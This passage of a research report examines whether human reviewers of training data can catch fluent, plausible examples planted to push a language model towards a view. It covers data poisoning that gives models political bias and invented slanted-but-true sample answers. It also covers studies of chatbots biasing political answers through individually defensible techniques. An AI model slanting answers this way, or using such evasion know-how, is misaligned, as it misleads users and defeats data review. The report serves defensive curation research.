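# Can human data reviewers notice fluent, plausible training examples with an agenda?

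## What reviewers are asked to notice, and how noticing is measured

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then on smaller collections that show how it should answer. Each item in this data is a training example, such as a web page, a question with an exemplary answer, or two answers with the better one marked. Developers pay people to write, rank and check these examples. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who reads training examples to accept, reject, label or rank them, whether a crowdworker paid per task or a physician checking medical answers.

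Garbled text, rudeness and wrong sums are the easy part of that job. The hard case is an example that reads well, sounds plausible and comes from someone with an agenda, meaning an aim to move the model or its readers towards a view, product or belief. Such an item is a planted example. Slant is something else. It is a property of the text: wording, selection or emphasis that favours one side, whether or not any sentence is false. Slant can turn up with no agenda behind it. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, describe a company that asks for politically balanced news articles and still ends up with a collection that leans one way on some issues. (In their tests, a biased share of at most 2 per cent was enough to give GPT-4o a strong political bias.)

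### Where people touch the data

Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The data includes crawled web pages, private datasets from other companies, machine-written text and preference data. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 50,000 years to read it all, so people work on small parts of it.

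Some reviewers also write training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" among its sources. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a pipeline in which experts wrote answers or approved a model's, and each answer was paired with a model answer that an expert had rejected. Each team reviewed its own answers, and team leads rechecked those that a language model had rated low in quality. After the experts had finished, a language model also tidied grammar, format and style. This process gave team leads no particular reason to check an answer that was slanted but well written.

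Other reviewers see a question and two answers and pick the better answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowdworkers. What counts as better depends on the instructions. To check a newly trained model, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) told annotators to consider instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. That list does not include whether an answer favours a side. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let annotators use search engines and chatbots, and gave priority to pairs with an objective, uncontroversial answer. That is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it gives lower priority to contested questions, where slant matters most.

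Checks on the rankers are mostly meant to catch carelessness. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to justify 28 per cent of their choices in writing, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. Grounds for removal included repeated low-quality feedback, pasted answers and suspected use of AI. A diligent annotator with an agenda could pass all of these checks.

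Some reviewers spot-check text that was bought, scraped or generated. *QUEST* (Xie et al., 2026) trained research agents on machine-generated tasks and had people inspect a random sample of 200 tasks, some of which took more than an hour each. The inspectors checked whether the task was clear, the scoring rules were valid and the final answer was correct, and between 96 and 100 per cent of examples passed on each criterion. Slant was not a criterion, so the pass rates don't measure it. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, also used manual inspection, but typically of samples that its cleaning software had already rejected, to understand noise such as scanning errors and spam. A fluent planted article would more likely be in the text that the software accepted.

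### Source, truth and slant

A reviewer can judge a text's source (who wrote it), its truth, or its slant (whether it favours a side). Research on whether people can "detect" machine-written propaganda often doesn't distinguish between these judgements, and a good score on one is weak evidence of skill at another.

*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that judging a text's source and judging its truth are different skills. In the study, 504 people read short news fragments and judged both whether a machine had written each one and whether it was real news. On machine-written fragments that were true, participants got the source right 44.6 per cent of the time and the truth right 65.8 per cent of the time. Only one of the two skills seemed to decline as people read more fragments. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2 per cent over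 the first ten fragments to 60.9 per cent over the third ten, while accuracy on source stayed near 56 per cent. This decline is an exploratory result, because the analysis did not account for differences between participants or for people dropping out. None of the models that wrote the fragments is newer than GPT-4o.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave each of 99 students one chatbot dialogue about exercise and mental health. Students who were more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge found the pseudoscientific dialogues less credible, but they were no better at telling that an AI had taken part.

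Judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text is almost useless for someone curating training data. Developers include machine-written text in their collections on purpose, so machine authorship is not a reason to reject an item. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation.

Truth matters more, but true statements can also be slanted. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example from a conservative German newspaper, which reported a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that half of those surveyed found ARD's political programmes balanced and 22 percent thought they leaned left. Both figures were accurate, but the newspaper left out the 19 percent who thought the programmes leaned right. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong in that sentence, and a reader could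 find the omission only by noticing that the figures don't total 100 percent or by looking up the poll.

Omission is hard to study for the same reason. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) treats other accounts of the same event as necessary for spotting what a story has played down. Some researchers leave omission out of their studies. For *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023), experts labelled news sentences using a list of bias types from AllSides, a company that rates media outlets. The study used 12 of the types and dropped slant, omission, story choice and photo bias because these did not fit sentence-by-sentence labelling. A high score on such a task shows skill at noticing loaded words and similar local signs.

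### The tram example

Take the question "Should a town of 50,000 people build a tram line?" Here is a balanced answer, invented for the purpose:

The choice between a tram and a bus depends mainly on how many people travel along one route. A tram can carry more passengers than a bus, so a busy line may need fewer drivers. But the town has to pay for track, wires and a depot before the line opens, and it cannot easily move the line later. A bus route costs less to start and is easy to change, though a crowded one can cost more to run. Some tram projects have gone far over budget, and others have filled up quickly. The council should get a passenger forecast, and a price for a good bus service, before it decides.

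And here is a slanted one:

> A town of 50,000 can build a tram line, but it should consider the cost carefully first. It has to pay for track, wires and a depot before the first passenger boards. Construction can close streets, and shops along the route can lose trade while the work goes on. Some tram projects have gone far over budget. Supporters say trams attract people who would not take a bus. A bus route can start on existing streets, and the council can change it if demand shifts.

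The second answer is coherent, polite and on topic, and every sentence in it is true. It falls short on only one of the usual ranking criteria, completeness, and a reviewer would notice that only if they already knew what a fuller answer would contain. If the answer it was paired with were clumsy, an annotator who preferred the slanted one would be following the instructions correctly.

An attentive reviewer could still notice signs of a slant. The example states the costs of trams as fact but attributes the one point in their favour to "supporters". It mentions budget overruns but no successes, omits capacity and running costs, and ends in favour of the bus. But each of these choices has an innocent explanation. Perhaps the writer wanted to be brief, or honestly thinks that small towns underestimate the cost.

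Suppose that one supplier delivers 200 answers about tram lines in 200 different towns, and that ordinary writers end such answers with the bus half the time, while writers with an agenda against trams do so 80 per cent of the time. A single answer that ends with the bus is almost no evidence of an agenda. A reviewer who began by thinking that 1 answer in 100 was planted should now think 1.6 in 100. Over the whole batch, ordinary writing would produce about 100 such endings, with a standard deviation of 7. This supplier's batch has about 160, which is too many to put down to chance.

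In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe 38 techniques that bias chatbots' political answers, including adding caveats for one side only and scrutinising one side's ideas more harshly. They call each technique "individually defensible" and the resulting bias "only detectable in aggregate". Their test gives a model the same request about two counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism, and compares the answers. No existing model they tested scored above 47.4 per cent, where 100 per cent means even-handed framing. The scorer was a language model. The result is evidence that the unevenness appears when answers are compared in pairs, but it does not measure how often a person would miss it in a single answer.

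The matched question is useful here because 200 answers can lean one way without being slanted. If most towns of 50,000 lack the passengers for a tram, a fair batch will lean against trams too. The reviewer can ask the same supplier about new bus lanes and see whether those answers also urge the town to look hard at the cost. If they don't, the reviewer has found slant but not necessarily an agenda, since a supplier with one opinionated writer could produce the same batch. Someone also has to review the tram answers together, because if the developer shuffles them among 50 reviewers, each gets only four.

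### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a researcher mixes 100 slanted answers about trams with 100 balanced ones and asks two reviewers to flag the slanted ones. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of slanted answers they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of balanced answers they flag.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Reviewer B | 70% | 50% | 0.5 |

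A report that gave only the hit rate would rank A and B as equals. B is mostly just suspicious. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), separates the two things:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The formula assumes that every text makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that the reviewer flags any text that exceeds a personal threshold. Slanted texts produce more suspicion on average than other texts, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but does not change d′, at least if suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who flags at random has a d′ of 0.

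The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d′ to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, includes the usual correction of adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items before calculating the rate.

These definitions affect how to interpret some published percentages. The 44.6 per cent in *Interrupting the Chain* is a hit rate for identifying the source of one kind of text. A rate below one half need not mean that participants did worse than chance, because it could come from a habit of answering "human". Participants also judged whether machine-written fragments were true. They correctly called 75.1 per cent of the false fragments fake and wrongly called 34.2 per cent of the true ones fake, which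 gives a pooled d′ of about 1.1. This indicates a real but modest ability to tell false fragments from true ones, but the task did not test whether participants could detect slant.

The choice of measure can also change a study's result. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), participants marked biased words after seeing various visual aids. One aid, the Bias Gauge, improved their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that are biased with the share of biased words flagged. It did not reliably improve d′. Flagging more freely can sometimes raise F1 without improving discernment.

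The last quantity is the base rate, the share of planted items in the whole collection. In the experiment above it was one half. If reviewer A checks 10,000 answers of which 100 are slanted, A flags 70 of the slanted answers and 990 ordinary ones, so about 1 flag in 15 is right. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure at such a low base rate, because a reviewer who flags nothing is 99 per cent accurate.

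### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers can only calculate a hit rate, the share of slanted texts that reviewers catch, if they know which texts are slanted. Those who plant slanted texts know this, but those who collect real news articles usually don't, so they ask several annotators to label the same articles and report how much the annotators agree.

Raw agreement flatters, because people agree by chance. The standard correction for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

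κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Full agreement is 1 and chance level is 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels. Gamma is for annotators who mark stretches of text, and takes account of whether they marked the same stretch.

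Correcting for chance matters a great deal when slant is rare. If two annotators each flag five of 100 tram answers, with two in common, they agree on 94 answers. Chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is only 0.37. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a different labelling task, with 95 per cent raw agreement but only moderate kappa. It calls kappa "not meaningful" for such lopsided labels and recommends reporting other measures beside it. For planted text, the low kappa seems meaningful, because the annotators agreed on only two of the eight answers that either of them flagged. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics, warns that the number of annotators and the fineness of the labels also affect the results, which makes kappas from different studies hard to compare.

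Even a high kappa would not show whether reviewers can notice an agenda. "Annotator agreement should not be confused with correctness," according to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022), because annotators can share a systematic bias. Ten reviewers who check only facts will all pass the slanted tram answer, and so will ten who dislike trams. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since two careful people may disagree about what counts as slanted on a contested subject.

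### Readers are not curators

Most of the available studies test readers or annotators, and very few test people deciding what goes into a training collection. Experimenters often tell participants that there is something to find and make it common, which should help them, and a curator may have neither advantage. But participants may also have less time than a curator. In *Interrupting the Chain*, they spent a median of 34 seconds on each judgement. Annotators choosing between research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) were advised to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the project flagged any pair that took less than three. More time could help reviewers look up what an answer leaves out, provided they have been asked to check for omissions.

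## Annotation studies: people told to look for bias and propaganda

Reviewers of training data usually get general instructions about quality. Annotation studies make the task easier by telling people to look for bias or propaganda and defining the term. The annotators judged slant, and some also judged whether the slant served an aim. None had to say whether a machine wrote the text. If people do badly under these conditions, equally skilled reviewers whose instructions never mention slant will probably do worse.

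### Finding the biased word

Wikipedia asks its editors for a neutral point of view, and editors who rewrite a slanted passage often mention the policy in the comment they leave with the change. This gives researchers slanted text paired with a correction, which is rare. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) searched for such edits in the histories of 7,464 articles whose neutrality had been disputed. For their test, they kept 230 sentences in which an editor had changed exactly one word and asked crowdworkers to find that word in the uncorrected sentence.

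The edits fell into two classes. One is framing bias, which comes from words that take a side or add force. In one article, an editor changed "liberated" to "captured" in a description of Israeli forces taking the eastern half of Jerusalem. In another, an edit changed an artist's "fantastic" reproductions to "accurate" ones. Of 100 sampled edits, 57 dealt with framing bias, 38 of them with one-sided terms like "liberated" and 19 with intensifiers like "fantastic".

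The other 43 edits corrected what Recasens and colleagues call epistemological bias, where a word carries an assumption about whether something is true. A writer who reports that research "revealed" an effect of meditation assumes the effect is real. The editor's replacement, "indicated", leaves open whether it is. "Claimed" casts doubt on the speaker. "Murdered", which an editor replaced with "killed", adds that the killing was unlawful and planned. Linguists call an assumption like the one in "revealed" a presupposition. Readers can easily absorb it without considering it, because the sentence seems to be about something else.

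The crowdworkers did the job, titled "Find the biased word!", on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for small payments. They read Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and an example of each class of bias, then typed the word they thought was biased in each of ten sentences. Every sentence contained a bias. Ten people judged each sentence, spending about 24 seconds on it, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a short test of attention and English.

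Individuals found the editor's word in only 30 per cent of sentences. They were clearly not guessing, since two people choosing words at random would agree just 5.1 per cent of the time.

Pooling the answers helped less than one might expect. The most popular word matched the editor's in 37.39 per cent of sentences, and the editor's word was among the three most popular in 59.13 per cent. If each of the ten people had an independent 30 per cent chance of being right, and their wrong answers were scattered over the rest of the sentence, the right word would be the most popular in most sentences. So people must have been failing on the same sentences, often by choosing the same wrong word, and adding reviewers does little to correct mistakes that they share. The agreement figures support this. Pairs of workers chose the same word 40.73 per cent of the time, and both can have been right in at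 most 30 per cent of cases, so at least a quarter of their agreements were on a word that the editor had not changed.

One test sentence was about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology". The annotators picked "eschew", which sounds disapproving, but the editor had changed "orthodox", which takes a side in a dispute over whose theology is correct. Annotators most often missed words like this, which are one-sided only within a particular subject. They were better than the researchers' software at spotting intensifiers and about as good at spotting epistemological bias. This is a problem for curators because a careful writer with an agenda can delete an intensifier like "fantastic" and keep the loaded technical term.

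The 30 per cent may understate the workers' ability to spot bias, because the right answer was whatever one editor had changed, and another word in the sentence could have been biased too. One worker complained that some biases "seemed very slight if existent at all". A reviewer might also sense that a sentence is slanted without being able to identify the word responsible. In other respects the test was easy. The workers knew that every sentence was slanted, so they never had to decide whether anything was wrong, and the study has no false-alarm rate and no d′. The test also included only slant that a Wikipedia editor had already noticed.

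### What training changes

News articles come without an editor's corrections to check answers against, so studies of news measure agreement between annotators instead. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) picked 1,700 sentences from about 1,000 US news articles, favouring sentences that looked biased to them. The 784 crowdworkers first read detailed instructions with examples and passed a control question. Ten of them saw each sentence, marked the biased words and then labelled the whole sentence biased or impartial. Workers earned a small bonus for each marked word that another worker also marked, and lost a small amount for each that nobody else did. Agreement on whether a sentence was biased was still only 0.21 (Fleiss' kappa). It was higher among workers with similar politics, especially liberals, which suggests that some of the disagreement was political rather than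 careless.

Spinde, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, had workers on Prolific, a rival to Mechanical Turk, label 100 of the sentences. Their alpha was 0.144, against 0.101 for the original Mechanical Turk workers on the same sample. Two annotators who worked on media bias then labelled all 1,700 sentences using detailed guidelines, and their alpha was 0.419. That is about four times the Mechanical Turk figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the higher one comes from two people labelling 1,700 sentences and the lower one from a crowd labelling 100.

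*Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) makes a fairer comparison, because its eight trained annotators labelled the same 1,700 sentences as the MBIC crowd. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the crowd. Five of the eight then labelled another 2,000 sentences, and their alpha over all 3,700 was 0.40. Both of the trained annotators' scores are far below 0.667, which Krippendorff suggests as the lowest tolerable value. Two earlier crowdsourced collections described in the paper had agreement of about zero.

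The training was thorough. The annotators were master's students with grades in the top 20 per cent, in programmes taught entirely in English. Their guidelines were much more detailed than a crowdworker's, and they and the researchers revised them several times. During each annotator's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss the labels, which everyone submitted beforehand to prevent copying. Annotators had to give reasons for their choices, and the researchers discarded the work of one who could not. The students labelled about 40 sentences an hour, and each labelled at least 1,700. At that pace, the six-sentence slanted tram answer would take nine minutes to label.

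The students also flagged fewer sentences. By majority vote they called 43.88 per cent biased, while the crowd had called 59.88 per cent biased. The students may have learned to avoid the crowd's false alarms, or they may have learned to overlook real slant. Agreement among the students doesn't show which, because weekly discussion and the removal of one annotator could raise it whether or not their labels became more accurate.

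Spinde and colleagues limited BABE to bias by word choice in single sentences, so it does not test whether trained annotators notice omissions.

### Marking propaganda

Propaganda researchers usually break the problem down into techniques, to give annotators something more definite to look for than a general lean. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists 18 techniques, including loaded language, name calling, appeals to fear and the straw man. Professional annotators marked every passage that used one of them in 451 news articles, most of them from outlets that a rating site considers propagandistic. The list leaves out the main fault of the tram answer, card stacking (presenting only the facts that help one side), because annotators would have needed outside sources to judge it.

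Da San Martino and colleagues had considered using crowdworkers. In preliminary experiments, they found that the average annotator was unlikely to label a clearly propagandistic text as propaganda if she agreed with it. The paper gives no figures for this, but it may be the study's most worrying observation for someone checking training data. Reviewers who mostly share one outlook would be worst at catching planted examples that support it.

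Professionals did not agree much either. In a trial, four of them marked six articles independently. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 for the location of the passages and 0.31 for location and technique together. On the full collection, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 for location. The researchers noted that gamma is a strict measure but still thought the values were low. They added a second stage, in which each pair met with a third person, a consolidator, and agreed on the final labels.

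After that stage the figures run from 0.42 to 0.76, but they compare each annotator with final labels that the same annotator helped decide. They measure how much of each person's work was kept in the final labels, so they don't quite show that discussion resolved the disagreement. They don't measure whether two people reading a new article separately would now mark the same passages. The newest figures make the same kind of comparison. In *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Arabic and English texts with 23 techniques, gamma between individual annotators and the consolidated labels was 0.546 in Arabic and 0.535 in English.

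When the professionals disagreed, they seldom labelled the same passage with different techniques, since agreement on location alone was barely higher than agreement on location and technique. Usually one person had marked a passage and the other had marked nothing. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that the cause was mostly missed passages, but their numbers support this only by a narrow margin. Of 11,122 passages that a single annotator had marked, the group at its meetings kept 5,921, or 53 per cent, which the other annotator had therefore missed. The group dropped the remaining 47 per cent, which look more like false alarms.

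Both kinds of error matter to a curator, but the number of misses is striking. The finished collection has 7,485 marked passages. If each of the 5,921 corresponds to one of them, then nearly four in five were missed on the first reading by one of two professionals, even though the professionals knew the list of techniques and were searching mostly propagandistic outlets. The annotators also differed in how freely they flagged passages. Of the marks that nobody else had made, 70 per cent of one annotator's were kept in the meetings, but only 31 per cent of another's.

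The work took 395 hours, or a little under an hour of labour per article. A reviewer deciding only whether to accept or reject an article would not need to find every passage, because one clear instance might be enough. Reviewers can therefore agree well on whole articles even when they agree little on passages.

### Naming the aim

Reviewers have to infer an agenda, because unlike a propaganda technique, it isn't visible in the wording. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tried to label the aim directly in tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. Five annotators familiar with propaganda research first described in their own words what the writers of 300 tweets were trying to achieve. The group then sorted these descriptions, with help from GPT-4, into 17 labels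 under broad headings such as shifting blame or manufacturing consent.

On propaganda tweets, annotators using the new labels reached a kappa of 0.309, compared with 0.594 for an existing scheme based on techniques. The comparison is not exact because the two sets of tweets were different. Stähelin and colleagues say that annotators often disagreed because several aims were plausible at once, and that unclear guidelines were not the main problem. In one case, seven votes were split between delegitimising an opponent, shifting blame and distorting reality.

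Those annotators only had to say which aim a piece of propaganda served. A reviewer of training data must first decide whether a text has an aim at all, and when the text is fluent and moderate, an innocent explanation is usually plausible too. Broader categories can help annotators agree. When the researchers merged the older scheme's techniques into six groups, four annotators reached an alpha of 0.78, though they could see the earlier technique labels while they worked.

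### When propaganda is overt

People do much better with whole articles that openly take a side. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had language models write news articles from one-sentence theses, using one prompt for propaganda and another for neutral reporting. Three experts, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then labelled 200 articles written by Llama 3.1 without knowing how an automatic detector had classified them. One expert read all 200 and the other two read 100 each. Their agreement on whether an article was propaganda was high, with an alpha of 0.83.

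This agreement is very high for the field, and the prompts explain a good deal of it. The propaganda prompt asked for an "extreme and uncompromising viewpoint", a passionate and urgent tone, and bold claims, while the neutral prompt asked the model to remove emotionally charged language. An expert could have sorted most of the articles by tone. Even on these articles, agreement was lower for the subtler techniques, with kappas of 0.56 for exaggeration and 0.46 and 0.30 for casting doubt. The paper compares the experts with each other and with the detector, but not with the prompt behind each article, so it doesn't show how often the experts caught the articles written as propaganda.

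The same three people had already labelled 500 human-written news articles while the detector was being built. Their kappas were 0.62 and 0.60 after a training exercise, and rose to 0.87 and 0.84 after they discussed the articles and did a second round of labelling. The earlier figures are probably the better guide to how trained readers do on ordinary articles they judge alone.

Propaganda written by people can be just as easy to tell apart from ordinary news. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing propaganda*, took 48 French-language articles from five websites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, or Viginum, a French state agency, had identified as sources of propaganda. All five sites had appeared after the invasion of Ukraine. The researchers mixed these articles with 47 from national newspapers, removed the web addresses and gave them all to six annotators, including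 the experiment's designers. Each annotator decided which of 11 labels applied to each article, such as "Exaggeration", "Adequate Sources" and "Fake News".

One label, "Propaganda", comes close to a judgement of agenda. Annotators were to choose it if an article was biased and "seems to serve above all the interests of a state or organization". They rarely applied it to the newspapers, and they never applied "Fake News" or "False Information" to them. Ten of the 11 labels separated the two sorts of press. The exception was "Satirical", which hardly anyone used. Five articles included text that revealed their source, and 11 broke off at a paywall, which suggests that a newspaper published them. The main contrasts remained when the researchers excluded all 16.

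Despite the low kappas, trained readers can often recognise propaganda when they have a whole article, a definition and a pile that is half propaganda. But the French study compares averages over the two piles, so some propaganda articles may still have got past most of the annotators. Agreement was also lower on the propaganda than on the newspapers for every label. The propaganda websites wanted to rouse their readers, but a supplier who plants examples in training data doesn't need to, since a mild text can have an effect as one of hundreds.

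### Shared guidelines and rival teams

The best evidence on whether good guidelines will at least make a developer's reviewers consistent comes from a competition. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams annotated Facebook posts about the war in Gaza in five languages, with machine translations into English and Arabic. The organisers fixed the labels, and each team wrote its own guidelines for applying them. Sixteen teams labelled bias, identifying whom a post was biased against, and six labelled propaganda.

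Within teams, the average kappa was 0.445 for bias and 0.401 for propaganda. Between annotators from different teams it was 0.219 and 0.191. (The organisers measured the two on different sets of posts.) Some teams were far more consistent than the average, as these results for bias show:

| Team | Kappa within the team | Kappa with other teams |
|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 0.788 | 0.277 |
| JusticeLeague | 0.644 | 0.199 |
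| Sina | 0.614 | 0.118 |
| The Lexicon Ladies | 0.372 | 0.291 |
| Average of 16 teams | 0.445 | 0.219 |

NLPColab's 21 annotators reached an agreement of 0.788 among themselves, which is impressive for so many people. A large group can evidently learn to label bias alike, even on a subject this divisive. But they agreed with outsiders slightly less than the Lexicon Ladies did, even though the Lexicon Ladies' agreement with each other was less than half as high. Sina's annotators also agreed well with each other but poorly with almost everybody else. A team can become consistent by adopting its own definition of bias, and a developer who checked only whether its reviewers agreed with each other would not notice.

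It's also unclear how much the written guidelines contributed to agreement. The organisers scored each team's guidelines against an eight-point checklist covering things such as examples, ambiguous cases and quality standards. The five teams whose bias guidelines met all eight points had an average within-team kappa of 0.35, while the three that met only three points averaged 0.47. With so few teams, this difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that discussion, practice or a common outlook contributed at least as much as the guidelines.

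### Two versions side by side

Much of the disagreement so far could come from people having different thresholds for calling an article biased. Two readers may both see that an article leans a little, but only one may think it leans enough to call it biased. Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2024), in *It's All Relative*, add that the threshold varies by subject. A Wikipedia article considered neutral on a political controversy may contain more opinion than a "biased" article about a settled scientific fact. They therefore propose asking which of two texts is more biased.

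Suresh and colleagues collected 895,957 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia revisions, one from before and one from after an edit meant to restore neutrality. As a human benchmark, one of the researchers judged which revision was more biased in 100 random pairs and was right 74 per cent of the time (plus or minus 8.6 points). Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers' best simple model scored 76.84 per cent, and counting the words on Wikipedia's list of suspicious expressions scored 63.4 per cent.

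Part of the advantage of comparison is mathematical. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, a reader who judges texts one at a time, half of them slanted, and who uses the best possible threshold, will be right with probability

Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A reader who sees a slanted and a neutral text together needs no threshold, because it is enough to pick the more suspicious one. That reader will be right with probability

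Φ(d′ / √2)

A score of 74 per cent on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. With the same sensitivity, a reader would judge only about 68 per cent of single texts correctly. The gap is probably wider in practice. Two revisions of one article share their subject, their sources and most of their sentences, so nearly everything that might confuse the reader cancels out, which doesn't happen with single articles on mixed subjects.

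The experience of other researchers fits this. Suresh and colleagues cite De Kock and Vlachos (2022), in *Leveraging Wikipedia article evolution for promotional tone detection*, among others, for the finding that people agree more, and are right more often, when they compare texts than when they classify them singly. De Kock and Vlachos also found that software gains from comparison. They trained models to detect promotional tone by giving them two versions of an article at once, which improved the accuracy of all four designs they tried. (For *More Than Words* (2021), people judged promotional tone from single snippets, with some passages highlighted by a model.)

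One person's score on 100 pairs is weak evidence, particularly when that person helped design the study. The author chose wrongly about a quarter of the time, even though each pair showed the original beside its corrected version and one of the two was always more biased.

A curator seldom has a corrected version to compare with the slanted one. Wikipedia's before-and-after pairs exist because an editor had already noticed the slant and removed it, which is the job the curator is trying to do. A supplier who writes a slanted answer about trams delivers only that answer, and there may never have been a neutral draft. Preference data does come in pairs, but both answers may lean the same way, and they usually differ in length, accuracy and style, which the annotator also has to weigh. A curator could pay an unconnected writer for a second answer to the same question, but the two answers would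 differ in almost every sentence, so they would be much harder to compare than two Wikipedia revisions. The comparison would still show only which answer leans further, not whether either leans far enough to reject.

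## Experiments on machine-written news and misinformation

Experimenters who commission their own texts know who wrote each one and whether it is true, so they can count hits and false alarms. However, they seldom ask participants about slant. Participants in the experiments below judged who or what wrote a text or whether it was true, and they knew they were being tested.

### One dataset, four papers

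In April 2026, Loth and colleagues published *Can Humans Tell?*, an experiment in which 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements. As in *Interrupting the Chain*, people read short news fragments on a website and judged the source and truth of each on separate sliders. Six language models, from the small open model Gemma 7B to GPT-4o, had written nearly all the fragments.

The average source scores for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which was not statistically significant. Cohen's d resembles d′ but uses ratings instead of flags. No model was reliably easier to recognise than the others.

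This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because few of the judgements were of human text. About 98 per cent of the fragments were machine-written, so if people saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements were of human text. That gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for d of −0.25 to 0.33. Someone with a d of 0.33 would be right about 57 per cent of the time on an even mix of human and machine text. The result makes good detection very unlikely, but a slight ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

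Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 fragments, but after about 30 their accuracy declined and they increasingly answered "fake". This could matter a great deal to a developer, since a paid reviewer might read 30 short items in an hour. But the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements, an average of 2.2 each. At most 43 people can have judged 30 fragments, even if everyone else judged only one, and people who continue that long may differ from those who stop. The paper also gives a median of 12 fragments per person and a minimum of five, which is impossible if the totals are correct.

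Three other papers by the same group should count with *Can Humans Tell?* as one study, not as independent confirmation. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 918 judgements by 154 people on the same website. *Interrupting the Chain*, with 504 participants and 2,438 judgements, cites the same archived dataset as *Can Humans Tell?*. Their statistics also overlap. The comparison of models in *Can Humans Tell?* implies 2,355 judgements of machine-written text, which is more than that paper's own total but exactly the number that *Interrupting the Chain* lists by model. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes the website and adds no experiment.

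Comparing the versions is still useful, because some early findings did not last. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, participants rated GPT-4's text as far more human than any other model's. On a scale where 0 means definitely human, it averaged 0.20, and the next model averaged 0.44. In *Can Humans Tell?*, every model scored between 0.44 and 0.55. Both papers report that people more familiar with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. In *Interrupting the Chain*, that correlation had almost vanished, and people more familiar with fake news were more suspicious instead.

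The fatigue result is also unsettled. In *Interrupting the Chain*, accuracy at spotting fake news had already fallen by fragments 21 to 30, earlier than in *Can Humans Tell?*. If that accuracy is the share of false fragments people caught, a growing tendency to answer "fake" should have raised it. A developer has reason to test its own reviewers late in a shift, but these papers don't reliably show how fast people tire.

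Judgements that took longer than 34 seconds were right about whether a fragment was true 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for faster ones. They were right about its source 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for faster ones. Nobody assigned people to be slow or fast, so those who took longer may already have been better at the task.

### Local knowledge and false evidence

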